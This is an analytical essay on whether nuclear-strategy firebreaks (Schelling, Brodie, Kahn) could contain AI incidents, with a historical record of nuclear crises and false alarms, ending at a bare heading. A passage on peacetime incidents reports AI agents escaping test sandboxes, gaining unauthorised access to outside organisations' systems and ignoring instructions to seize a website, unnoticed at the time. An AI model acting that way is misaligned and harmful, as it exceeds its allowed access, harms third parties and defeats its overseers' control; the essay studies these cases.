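# Firebreaks between limited and catastrophic AI incidents: what nuclear strategy can and cannot teach

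## What a firebreak is and which AI incidents are in question

In forestry, a firebreak is a strip of land cleared of trees and brush so that a fire reaching it runs out of fuel. In nuclear strategy, it is a line that both sides recognise and at which both expect escalation to stop. Strategists usually mean the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Two armies can bomb and shell each other for months without crossing it, but one small nuclear shell would cross it, even if that shell killed fewer people than the previous night's bombing.

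Whether a comparable line could contain an AI incident depends a good deal on the kind of incident. A limited incident is an event involving AI that does only local harm and leaves the people responsible able to choose what happens next. A catastrophic incident causes mass casualties or a lasting loss of control, and a nuclear war that AI helped start would count as one. An AI firebreak would have to keep limited incidents from becoming catastrophic.

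The word "firebreak" entered nuclear strategy in the early 1960s. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bernard Brodie (1965) credited the first use he knew of to Alain Enthoven, an official in the Pentagon comptroller's office. Enthoven gave several speeches on the subject, and one at Loyola University in Los Angeles on 10 February 1963 drew particular attention. Brodie added that the idea was older than the word, and that he had written in 1959 of "the vast watershed of difference" between using nuclear weapons and not using them. By May 1966 the U.S. Naval Institute was printing the phrase "conventional-nuclear firebreak" as the name of a familiar issue.

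Enthoven described the firebreak as "a recognizable, qualitative distinction" on which both combatants could agree "if they want to". The strategist Herman Kahn quoted this description in a passage that appears in a Hudson Institute collection of his work. A firebreak works only while the enemy accepts it, unlike a trench or a river, which obstructs even an enemy who would rather it were not there. Brodie objected to the defence policy that Enthoven's school built on the idea, but he agreed that the opponent has to believe in the line about as strongly as one does oneself.

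Brodie also noticed that people were using the word "firebreak" for two things. One was the fact that most of the world regards nuclear weapons as different in kind from conventional ones. The other was a programme to strengthen that distinction, promote it to allies and adversaries, and build conventional forces large enough that nobody would need to use nuclear weapons. Brodie accepted the fact but rejected the programme.

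### How conflicts escalate

"Escalation" was a fairly new military word in 1965. According to Brodie, it had first meant a jump from limited to general war and was coming to mean any growth in a conflict. Some writers used it for a deliberate step, others for a process that had got out of control.

Later writers made this idea more precise. Forrest Morgan (2012), in *Dancing with the Bear*, a study of how NATO could keep a war with Russia limited, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. More intense fighting is therefore not always escalation. Sending another division could be a serious escalation in a war where both governments had been holding troops back to keep the fighting small, but not in one where each side already expects the other to commit all its conventional forces.

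Escalation happens in three ways. It is deliberate when a party knowingly crosses an opponent's threshold, as the United States did when it began firebombing Japanese cities in 1945. It is inadvertent when a party acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see a threshold crossed. Morgan's clearest example is NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995. Planners wanted to weaken dense Serbian air defences before sending ordinary aircraft, and they chose stealth fighters and Tomahawk cruise missiles because those were available and suited to the job. Serbian leaders saw the new weapons as a major escalation.

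Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in authority chose. On 24 August 1940 German aircraft bombed London by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin the following night. Some historians think the Berlin raid helped bring on the Blitz by enraging Hitler; others think he would have bombed London anyway.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation need different remedies. A threat can deter deliberate escalation, but it does little to stop an opponent from inadvertently crossing a threshold it cannot see. To prevent that, each side needs to find out where the other's thresholds lie and disclose its own. Governments are often reluctant to do so. France, for instance, warns that threats to its "vital interests" risk nuclear retaliation but declines to specify those interests, since an enemy could use a published threshold to judge how far it can safely go. Accidents cannot be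 deterred, but good engineering, training and discipline make them rarer. When one happens, much depends on whether the injured side allows for the possibility of a mistake.

A well-known firebreak helps prevent deliberate escalation by marking the step that will bring the worst consequences. It also helps prevent inadvertent escalation, because nobody can cross it without realizing. It can't prevent an accident and can help only afterwards, by giving the other side a reason not to cross the firebreak in response.

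### Where the line sits on Kahn's ladder

The best-known picture of escalation is the forty-four-rung ladder that Kahn published in *On Escalation* in 1965. The rungs run from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. The Harvard Crimson's review (1965) counted six thresholds, which divide the rungs into seven groups that the Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) calls units. The groups are easier to see in Kahn's second image, retold by Prospect, of escalation as a lift in a department store with seven floors, each with its own range of options. The parties can change how hard they are fighting while staying on one floor, but taking the lift to another changes the kind of conflict they are in.

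Daniel Post, a professor at the US Naval War College, used the war in Ukraine as a present-day example. He told *Prospect* that more Russian air sorties over Ukraine would be "not really escalation", while Russian strikes on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would raise the war to a new level.

Kahn put the nuclear line on this ladder just after the first nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon first goes off at rung 15, "Barely Nuclear War", which is in the third group of rungs, but the first heading to mention the use of nuclear weapons is that of the fourth group, the "Bizarre Crises". Kahn explained that both sides would presumably accept a rung-15 explosion as an accident or a limited episode. So even in this very schematic picture, whether the firebreak survives depends on how the two governments understand the explosion, and it might survive a single detonation that both regard as a mistake.

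Once a war has started, Kahn wrote, no line other than the nuclear threshold is "so clear, so sanctified by convention, so ratified by emotion", or so easy to define. This makes it the standard example of a focal point, an idea that the economist Thomas Schelling had worked out. A focal point is a stopping place that parties settle on without an agreement because it stands out to all of them.

The ladder has faults, and Kahn knew most of them. He called it a "methodological device" for listing options, and he drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that looked quite different from the American one. Morgan objects that real opponents rarely agree on which rung they are on and often do not fully control their own forces. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, argues that the whole Cold War literature relied on rational choice, which might be scarce after a first nuclear explosion.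 These are good reasons not to use the ladder as a forecast, but it still shows the difference between a rung and a threshold. Researchers have recently used it to build simulated crises for AI models.

### Thresholds, red lines and taboos

Writers on escalation use several neighbouring words loosely, and with AI the differences between them matter more than usual.

A threshold is any point in an escalation that at least one party treats as a change in the kind of conflict. In Morgan's account, thresholds exist only in the minds of those involved, so the Bosnian Serb leaders could have one that NATO's planners did not know about. Thresholds can also be firmer than they look. In 1914, German leaders assumed that Britain would not fight to uphold a guarantee of Belgium's neutrality from the previous century, but it did.

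A firebreak is a threshold that both sides recognise and where both expect escalation to stop. Belgian neutrality was a threshold for Britain in 1914, but it was not a firebreak by this definition.

A red line is a limit that one party declares, with or without a stated penalty. It becomes a firebreak only if others accept it, and they may well not. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024, for example, puts greater weight on "aerospace attacks" as grounds for nuclear use and explicitly includes drone attacks. Ukraine did not treat this limit as a place to stop. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and the strikes on bomber bases continued in 2025.

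The nuclear taboo is the shared belief that using nuclear weapons is illegitimate. It may be one reason the nuclear firebreak is strong, and fear of retaliation may be another. Even a government that did not fear retaliation from a much weaker enemy might refrain from using nuclear weapons because it thought their use was wrong, or because it expected everyone else to think so. The difference matters for a new firebreak around AI because fear might support it from the first day, while a taboo would take time to develop.

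### Three kinds of AI incident

The first kind is an attack on something that should not have been attacked, carried out by an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. SIPRI's 2025 study of military AI and nuclear escalation describes machine-learning systems as brittle, opaque and open to enemy tampering, and warns that they could misidentify threats. Such an error might kill civilians or sink a neutral ship, as human errors have done. The nuclear danger arises because armed forces use much of the same equipment for conventional and nuclear purposes. The United States relies on the same early-warning satellites to detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander system can launch missiles with either kind of warhead. An autonomous weapon that destroyed an Iskander launcher as a routine battlefield target would, in Moscow's view,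 have struck part of Russia's nuclear force.

In the second kind, AI advice or an AI warning misleads leaders during a nuclear crisis. The AI is part of a decision-support system, software that gives commanders assessments or options but does not act itself. Some of these systems organise information, some predict events and some recommend actions, and SIPRI sees a way each could go wrong. A system that predicts a ballistic missile's impact point very well may still be poor at inferring what an enemy government intends. Its users may also show automation bias, accepting its output without much scrutiny, especially when they have only minutes to decide. Russia and the United States both keep nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report an alarm that turned out to be false. The worry is that a more trusting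 officer, or one with a more persuasive system, would have reported it.

In both of these military cases, the path to catastrophe is still hypothetical. SIPRI reasons from known technical weaknesses and old near misses, and describes no nuclear crisis that AI has caused.

In the third kind of incident, an AI agent harms outside computer systems in peacetime. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, using software tools, with little supervision. Such incidents have already happened in limited form. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised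 access to the real systems of three organisations. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes an earlier case in May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the European Commission is now preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

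### Who is able to stop

A firebreak depends on people being able to choose to stop escalating. In Kahn's account, governments climb the escalation ladder mostly by choice, and the line between conventional and nuclear war gives them a point at which they can decide to stop. AI incidents differ greatly in how much of that choice people still have.

A mistaken strike by an autonomous weapon is an accident, since nobody chose the target, but the government that was hit can still ask what happened before it decides how to respond. Leaders on both sides showed similar restraint after an American reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, and the American crew was home after 11 days. Escalation is harder to avoid if the response is also automatic, or if the fighting moves too fast for the government to ask what happened.

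In a crisis, AI could mislead leaders into believing that the enemy has already crossed the firebreak. They might then cross it themselves, even if they were trying hard to respect it. People would still make the decision, and SIPRI argues that the risk lies more in weakening the conditions for human judgement than in removing humans from the process.

When AI agents cause incidents in peacetime, there may be no decision for a firebreak to restrain. Anthropic found its three incidents only by going back through around 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither the company nor the affected organisations had detected the activity at the time. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue said of the OpenAI case, in a post quoted by DW, that "all of this happened autonomously". People had earlier chosen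 how to build the tests and how well to seal them off, but while the intrusions were under way nobody was weighing whether to go further, and no opponent was watching to see whether they would. A developer can instruct an agent to stop at a given line, but if the report about the German website is right, thousands of agents ignored the instructions they had.

A circuit breaker is a different device, which automatically pauses machines until people can decide what to do. Unlike a firebreak, it doesn't depend on a shared belief or on an opponent accepting it, but it does need something that can detect the problem and halt the system. Neither would work against an incident that nobody notices for weeks.

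## What makes a limit hold: the theory and its critics

The best-known explanation of why a firebreak can hold comes from Thomas Schelling, who developed it around 1960, as a simpler explanation was becoming less convincing. People had thought of nuclear weapons as different because they were so much more powerful than any others. But by the end of the 1950s, designers could make one with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs. There were nuclear depth charges, rockets for air combat and small weapons for ground troops. Some military planners concluded that these were just another kind of artillery.

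In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reprinted 1980), Schelling agreed that physics no longer provided much of a dividing line between nuclear and conventional weapons. But he thought the planners had missed the point, because they considered only what the weapons do to a target and not how enemies find a place to stop.

### Bargaining without talking

When two governments at war both want to keep the war limited, they share an interest in having some boundary, but they can't sit down together and draft one. Each has to show the other where it means to stop through what it does and what it holds back from doing. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), which the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints in long extracts, Schelling observed that this kind of bargaining leaves "little room for fine print". Two governments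 that could negotiate at length could agree on a line of any shape across a country, but if they have to propose it through the movements of their armies, they need a line that both already recognize, such as a river, a frontier or a line of latitude.

One of his examples was the border between the Soviet Union and Iran. The land is much the same a hundred miles to either side, but if Western troops crossed the border, Soviet leaders would see no other obvious place where those troops might stop. Tolerating even a small incursion would mean conceding that Soviet territory was open to a gradually expanding war, so Soviet leaders would have a strong reason to hit back hard at the first crossing. Western commanders could work this out, which gave them a reason to stop at the border.

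"No nuclear weapons" is a line of the same sort, but "only small ones" isn't, because the size of the weapons, the targets and the means of delivery all vary by degrees. Schelling wrote, "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" A rule that allowed nuclear weapons only against troops in the field would leave open how close to a village they could fall, and a rule that allowed them only in desperate situations would leave open how desperate. Each government might have a sensible answer, but would have no reason to expect the other to choose the same one. New types of nuclear weapon made the problem worse, since each filled a gap that might have served as a natural limit.

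Schelling suggested a game that tests the point. Several people, working separately, each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons in as much detail as they like. The limit can cover the size of the weapons, the targets, who may use them, or whether a warning has to come first. The players win a prize only if they all write the same thing. He predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would match others, while those who chose more refined limits would match few or none, however good their proposals were. He did not think the game proved which limits would survive a war. The players want only to match each other, whereas governments at war also want to win.

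On this account, the line holds because each side expects the other to recognise it. Arrows kill people too, but soldiers don't treat them as forbidden, because everyone expects armies to use them whenever they are useful. There was a tradition of not using nuclear weapons, and each side knew that the other knew it. A government that broke this tradition would risk retaliation, and the two sides might then settle on a worse limit or find none. Both would also have less reason to trust the remaining limits.

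### When crossing pays

Much depends on whether the other side notices that a line has been crossed. Suppose a government would gain 20 units of whatever it values by crossing a line, and would lose 1,000 in an unlimited war. Crossing is worthwhile only if it brings less than a 2% chance of unlimited war, since 2% of 1,000 is 20.

Suppose also that when the other side recognises a crossing, unlimited war follows 10% of the time. If it recognises every crossing, the expected loss is 100, five times the gain, and a calculating government does not cross. If it recognises only one crossing in ten, the chance of unlimited war falls to 1% and the expected loss to 10, so the government crosses, even though the penalty for a recognised crossing is unchanged. The government breaks even when one crossing in five is recognised.

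False alarms weaken a limit in a similar way. If the other side would believe nine times out of ten that a government had crossed the limit even when it hadn't, that government would already face a 9% chance of unlimited war by holding back. Crossing would add only one percentage point, again too little to deter the government.

A line can fail in this way while the danger stays high. A government that judged each crossing worth a 1% risk would keep crossing, and its cumulative risk would reach nearly 10% after ten crossings and about 63% after a hundred.

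Real leaders don't know these numbers, and the 10% can change with what people expect. Schelling pointed out that if everybody expects things to get more dangerous once a nuclear weapon goes off, leaders will be reluctant to use one. But they will also expect rapid escalation if somebody does, and that expectation could make it more likely. In the example, a stronger shared belief raises the 10%, which makes crossings rarer but each one worse.

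### Wearing a line down, and going past it

If a line consists of expectations, governments can strengthen or weaken it in peacetime by how they talk and behave. Schelling advised anyone who wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons to erode the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, for example with a programme of nuclear explosions for earth-moving, until people got used to them. He thought those who valued the distinction should favour suspending nuclear tests, and that even a long discussion of a suspension would help.

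His Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), shows how far defenders of the line took this reasoning. The neutron bomb was designed as a very small nuclear weapon that would kill mainly by radiation, with comparatively little blast. Its opponents objected that it was less terrible than other nuclear weapons. They argued that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never have used an ordinary one, and that larger weapons might follow by small steps. In the 1970s somebody proposed generating electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts reject this unanimously and without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to state. People sometimes compared the policy of refusing even small nuclear explosions to a recovering alcoholic's refusal of one little drink. Those who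 hold to it have to turn down uses that might be harmless or even valuable in themselves.

The effect of a first crossing is much less certain. In 1960 Schelling thought the main inhibition might disappear with the first use, and that no government could use nuclear weapons in one war and then count on the old distinction in the next. If the United States used them to defend Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast, he thought it should worry more about the precedent than about who held the island afterwards. He compared this to a pupil pulling a switch-blade on a teacher, which makes the knife the issue whatever they had been arguing about. China might respond with nuclear weapons just to avoid accepting a submissive role, even if they did not help its invasion. By 2005 Schelling was less confident and said that "we do not know". The horror of another nuclear explosion might strengthen the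 inhibition, or the weapons might come to seem useful.

Schelling himself was willing to consider crossing the nuclear line. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, describes a paper by Schelling that President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of 1961. In it, Schelling recommended that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should choose targets to send Soviet leaders a message about risk, and treat any military damage as incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought this was "a mug's game". He worried that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side stopped sending messages and sought the advantages of a first strike. Schelling's own theory of limits gives good grounds for this worry, because under that theory there is no obvious place to stop once the nuclear line is crossed.

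### Brodie's objections

Bernard Brodie objected that firebreak advocates relied on a mechanical barrier instead of on the wills and fears of the opponents. In a 1965 memorandum, he set out the assumptions he detected behind their arguments, though he granted that they would not have put them this way themselves. They assumed that both sides would probably outbid each other in violence all the way up to the nuclear line, and that once there, both would be grateful for it and not ready to go further. They also assumed that the line would be more likely to hold at a high level of conventional fighting than at a low one. Brodie found this last assumption especially doubtful and thought it easy to find reasons to suspect the opposite.

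The advocates, for example, rejected limits on the size of nuclear weapons because the enemy might mistake or exaggerate a bomb's size and reply with a bigger one. Brodie remarked that they never seemed to ask whether the enemy would want to treat the bomb as bigger than it was. A government that dreaded nuclear war would have every reason to treat a small bomb as small. Brodie also thought that people who fear and abhor a weapon are less likely to use it automatically in response to any signal, including the enemy's use of it. The common view that any nuclear use would set off uncontrolled escalation was, he wrote, "based entirely on intuition". His own view, that using or threatening to use small nuclear weapons might check a war's growth, was also untested.

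A firebreak also depends on both sides believing in it, and Soviet military theorists were sceptical, even derisive, about the American distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear war. Brodie thought this was fortunate, because Soviet leaders who believed that any fighting with the United States would quickly become nuclear had a reason to avoid fighting at all. He explained their retreat over Cuba in 1962 this way. If American officials persuaded them to trust the firebreak, they might come to see a conventional attack as fairly safe. He cited the French writer Raymond Aron, who had noticed that each superpower seemed to favour the strategic ideas that better suited the other's forces.

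### The stability–instability paradox

Brodie's warning closely resembles an idea that the political scientist Glenn Snyder discussed in the same year, now called the stability–instability paradox. It holds that as the balance between two nuclear arsenals becomes more stable, peace at lower levels of violence becomes less stable. If each side can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, neither dares to start a nuclear war, and each may then feel freer to start a smaller war. Michael Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) traces an earlier version to the British strategist B.H. Liddell Hart, who wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely.

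Snyder was writing about arsenals and Brodie about trust in a line, but both arsenals and trust can remove the fear that a small war will turn into a nuclear one. Using the earlier numbers, suppose a government would gain 20 from a conventional attack and thinks there is a 5% chance that the attack will end in an unlimited war, in which it would lose 1,000. The expected loss is 50, so it does not attack. If a firebreak that everyone trusts cuts the chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to 10 and the attack looks worthwhile.

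It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. Krepon noted that Snyder followed the often-quoted sentence in his essay with the remark that "one could argue precisely the opposite". Robert Jervis, who stated the paradox neatly in 1984, also doubted that stable arsenals made conventional war more likely, because an attacker could never be sure that events would stay under control. Kapur, in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), accepts that the paradox encouraged violence between the United States and the Soviet Union but argues that it does not explain the fighting between India and Pakistan.

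Statistical studies disagree as well. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, point out that earlier studies compared pairs of nuclear states with every other pair of countries, including pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey that were unlikely to fight each other. From 1954 to 2010, on a conflict scale where the highest score was 7, pairs of nuclear states averaged 0.25 and pairs without nuclear weapons averaged 0.01. This difference does not by itself establish the paradox, because countries with dangerous enemies are also the most likely to build nuclear weapons.

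For a fairer comparison, Bailo and Goldsmith combined data from other pairs of countries to estimate how much conflict three pairs would have had without nuclear weapons: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. Only one of the three fit the paradox. Three pairs are too few to settle whether the paradox holds, and the study measures the effect of having nuclear weapons, which is not quite the same as the effect of trusting a firebreak. Still, the result counts against treating the paradox as a law.

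*Threading the Needle* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that a state can force concessions from a nuclear rival by threatening it with a limited conventional defeat. To do so, the state needs strong nuclear forces of its own and a way to win while limiting where it fights, what it attacks, how large a force it uses and how long it takes. The restraint needed to avoid escalation also makes winning harder, so the opportunities should be rare. Some of these limits meet Schelling's standard better than others, because a border or a ban on attacking missile submarines can be all-or-nothing, while the size and length of an operation are matters of degree.

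### The advocates' reply

By Brodie's account, the advocates conceded his point that Soviet disbelief in the firebreak might help to deter war, but they thought this disbelief would be much more dangerous if deterrence failed. They also regarded Soviet acceptance of the idea as inevitable and wanted to speed it up. Brodie called this "an honest conflict of goals" and a reasonable weighing of the risks, although he disagreed with their conclusion.

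The chance of nuclear war by escalation is the chance that a smaller war starts, multiplied by the chance that such a war turns nuclear. If trust in the firebreak made smaller wars three times as likely, it would still reduce the danger of nuclear war as long as it cut the chance of escalation to less than a third of what it had been. Brodie did not estimate either effect, and the advocates' arguments, as he reports them, contain no estimates. The comparison also leaves out the deaths in the additional conventional wars, which mattered a great deal to Europeans because the armies would have fought on their land.

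Throughout the 1960s the official Soviet position was that a war in Europe could not stay non-nuclear, but Schelling noted that the Soviet Union was spending heavily on non-nuclear forces there. Much of this went to aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, an ability that would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. NATO was building up its own conventional forces, and he called the result "unacknowledged but reciprocated arms control". Spending on this scale is better evidence of what a government believes than its doctrine is. It shows that Soviet planners thought a non-nuclear war was possible, but they might still have crossed the line if they were losing one.

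The criticism that he trusts a mechanical barrier does not fit Schelling well either, because his line exists only in the opponents' expectations and fears. It better fits anyone who treats the line as a substitute for finding out what the enemy wants. Still, Schelling's theory predicts which lines enemies are likely to notice and settle on, but not how much pressure they can face before one of them decides that losing would be worse than crossing the line.

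### Five tests for a proposed limit

Schelling and Brodie disagreed about how far to rely on a firebreak. Together, their arguments still suggest five questions for judging whether any proposed limit, on nuclear weapons or on AI, would hold.

1. Is the line discrete? An act should fall clearly on one side or the other. "No nuclear weapons" passes this test, and "only small ones" fails it.
2. Can the other side see a crossing? It has to notice real crossings often enough to make them risky, and it must not keep seeing crossings that never took place.
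3. Do both sides believe in it? Public statements are weak evidence either way, as the Soviet case shows. It is more telling if a government spends money on staying behind the line or gives up an advantage to do so.
4. Is it costly to cross? The cost may come from retaliation, or from losing a limit that the crosser also needed. It has to outweigh what the crosser stands to gain, which may be a great deal for a government that is losing a war.
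5. Does someone with the authority and the time to stop guard the line?

A limit that passed all five could still invite more fighting below it, so the tests can't settle whether it is worth having.

The last question comes mainly from Brodie, who named two dangers that could make a crisis over Berlin go out of control. One was that leaders might give way to rage or refuse to lose face. The other was "rigid mechanisms of military response", which tend to get into war plans and leave little room to judge the enemy's intentions. He believed that by 1965 both superpowers were building precautions against such reactions into their forces. The Korean War confirmed that the decision to use American nuclear weapons belonged to the president, but this protects the line against nuclear use only if the president has time to decide before the plan is under way.

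## Did the nuclear limit hold? The record since 1945

No government has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, so in that sense the limit has held. But leaders may also hold back because they have no bombs to spare or no target worth one, or because they are already winning. The limit itself made a difference only where leaders gave up something they wanted because getting it would have meant crossing from conventional to nuclear weapons.

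### Korea and the Taiwan Strait

On 28 November 1950 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, announced that he faced an "entirely new war" against 200,000 enemy troops, many of them Chinese (Truman Library 1950). Two days later President Truman told reporters that the United States would use every weapon it needed, including the atomic bomb, and that use of the bomb had always been under active consideration (Truman Library 1950). Within hours the White House explained that only the president could authorise the bomb and that he had not done so. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington anyway to argue against using it, and Brodie remarked that few people, if any, thought this odd.

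Brodie attributed the decision not to use the bomb in Korea mostly to four special circumstances. The United States had few bombs. Its officials underestimated what a bomb would do to targets such as bridges. They also believed that the North Korean attack was a Soviet feint and wanted to save the bombs for a war in Europe. Finally, the allies objected, especially Britain. Brodie thought the first three circumstances could not occur again. Only the allies' objections had much to do with the nuclear limit itself, and the shortage of bombs might have been enough to prevent their use without those objections. He also saw in the decision a feeling that nuclear weapons were different and that even a losing army needed a weighty reason to use them.

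Brodie thought American restraint might have contributed to China's decision to enter the Korean War. The Chinese had watched the Americans fight for five months, sometimes desperately, without using nuclear weapons. But Brodie also thought the Chinese had probably underestimated the bomb.

By February 1953 the Korean War was at a stalemate and Dwight Eisenhower was president. *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo* (Watts, 2013) describes the National Security Council meeting of 11 February. The two sides had set aside 28 square miles around Kaesong for armistice talks, and the Communist armies had filled the area with troops and supplies. Eisenhower said the United States should consider using tactical atomic weapons on it. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unwise to mention this to the allies, and Eisenhower agreed. John Foster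 Dulles, the secretary of state, wanted to break down the "false distinction" between atomic weapons and all others. At another council meeting seven weeks later, he and Eisenhower agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to go.

Dulles's complaint is good evidence that the line already constrained American policy, since he would hardly have campaigned against a distinction that nobody took seriously. It did so even though the two most powerful people in that policy wished it didn't. Fear for American cities was a weaker constraint at the time. According to Watts, until late 1955 the Soviet Union had no bomber that could hit the continental United States and return. The armistice of July 1953 spared Eisenhower from having to decide whether to cross the line, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped him.

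Eisenhower faced the question again in September 1954, when China began shelling Quemoy and other small islands that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast. Most of the Joint Chiefs favoured defending the islands, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In March 1955 he told reporters that he saw no reason not to use such weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". China offered talks in April and the shelling died down, so once again he did not have to decide whether to use them.

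The crisis of 1958 is more informative because a president overruled a nuclear plan that his officers had ready. When China resumed heavy shelling of Quemoy that August, American commanders had plans that relied on nuclear strikes against Chinese airfields. Brodie recalled that some people insisted on intervening with nuclear weapons or not at all. Eisenhower refused to approve nuclear strikes in advance and told the commanders to prepare to fight with conventional weapons first. The US Navy escorted supply ships to Quemoy, the garrison held out, and China eased the bombardment in October. But the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had threatened to retaliate for an attack on China, and fear of retaliation would also explain Eisenhower's decision.

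### Cuba, and one submarine

President Kennedy guessed that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, according to *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a set of Harvard lecture slides (Bunn, 2026). Yet neither he nor Khrushchev proposed to use a nuclear weapon first. The Joint Chiefs wanted air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, followed by an invasion, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

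A conventional American attack on Cuba could have started a nuclear war, because Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. American planners did not know this. Kennedy and Khrushchev both seem to have feared any fighting at all, which is different from trusting that the fighting would stay limited. Brodie found it "possibly alarming" that American officials who had spent months learning about flexible and limited responses went back, under pressure, to talking about pushing the button.

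On 27 October American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew were exhausted, overheated and out of contact with Moscow, and they could not tell whether a war had started. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to ready the torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be sailing with them, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave that order. The submarine surfaced and nobody fired.

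If Orlov was right, the limit held that afternoon because of who was on board. Khrushchev's wish to avoid nuclear war would have made no difference, since the officers could not ask him. The submarine did badly on the fifth test, which concerns who guards the line. Arkhipov had some time, but a frightened crew had the physical means to cross it on their own.

### Vietnam and the 1973 war

Vietnam is the strongest evidence that leaders would accept a painful loss rather than use nuclear weapons. Writing in 1965, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam and China was threatening to intervene, Brodie was struck that on both sides nuclear weapons "seem to be abstracted out of the situation". He wanted readers to notice that leaving them out had a drawback, though he thought it might be worth accepting.

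American leaders considered using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops were besieging the American base at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland began planning for possible nuclear use, and Washington made him stop. In April 1972 President Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb than take some of the other steps under discussion, and Kissinger replied that it would be too much. The United States never used nuclear weapons in the war, even though it lost more than 58,000 troops and was eventually defeated.

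North Vietnam could not have retaliated in kind, although the Soviet Union and China might have done so on its behalf. The military case for nuclear weapons was also weak. A group of scientists who studied the question for the Pentagon in 1966 found few targets in the jungle that would justify them. So factors other than the limit itself helped prevent nuclear use in Vietnam, too, but the war went on for years, and a government that badly wanted to win had many chances to reconsider.

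The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 produced two nuclear scares. In its first days, as Egyptian and Syrian forces advanced, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, reportedly refused. The story depends on the memory of one political aide, and Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. Later that month the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might act alone and send troops to Egypt. Nixon's advisers, meeting late at night without him, raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces. Brezhnev sent no troops, and the United Nations provided a peacekeeping force. Neither superpower was planning a nuclear attack, but Soviet officers might have mistaken the American signal for preparation to attack, and the crisis could have escalated inadvertently.

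### False alarms

The nuclear limit does not guard against a launch prompted by a false alarm, because the enemy seems to have crossed it already. The officer on duty only has to decide whether to trust his instruments.

In November 1979 American air defence screens showed a large Soviet attack because test data had got into the live system. A faulty computer chip caused more false warnings in June 1980. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear response. In each case people checked other sensors or waited, and the apparent threat disappeared.

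The most famous false alarm is the Soviet one of 26 September 1983. Watts writes that a satellite mistakenly reported "a massive U.S. launch" of missiles, but Petrov, who chose not to report the alarm, remembered five. He said he distrusted it partly because nobody would begin a nuclear war with so few. If the same fault had shown five hundred missiles, he would have lost one of his best reasons for doubting the alarm. By his account, neither the taboo nor the firebreak was part of his reasoning.

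Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about how dangerous it was. In *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, Jones, Blanton and Harper published a secret American intelligence review that had found relations between the superpowers on a "hair trigger". An American air force general had helped to stop the crisis from escalating by not raising his forces' alert, acting "out of instinct, not informed guidance". An article in War on the Rocks objects that American intelligence reports can't settle what Soviet leaders believed, and that historians should look in the archives of the former Warsaw Pact countries. It agrees with the American officials who thought at the time that Soviet leaders were not especially nervous. The archives are the right kind of evidence for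 what Soviet leaders believed, but they are less useful for judging what a few frightened people might have done if the general had raised the alert.

### From Kargil to Iran

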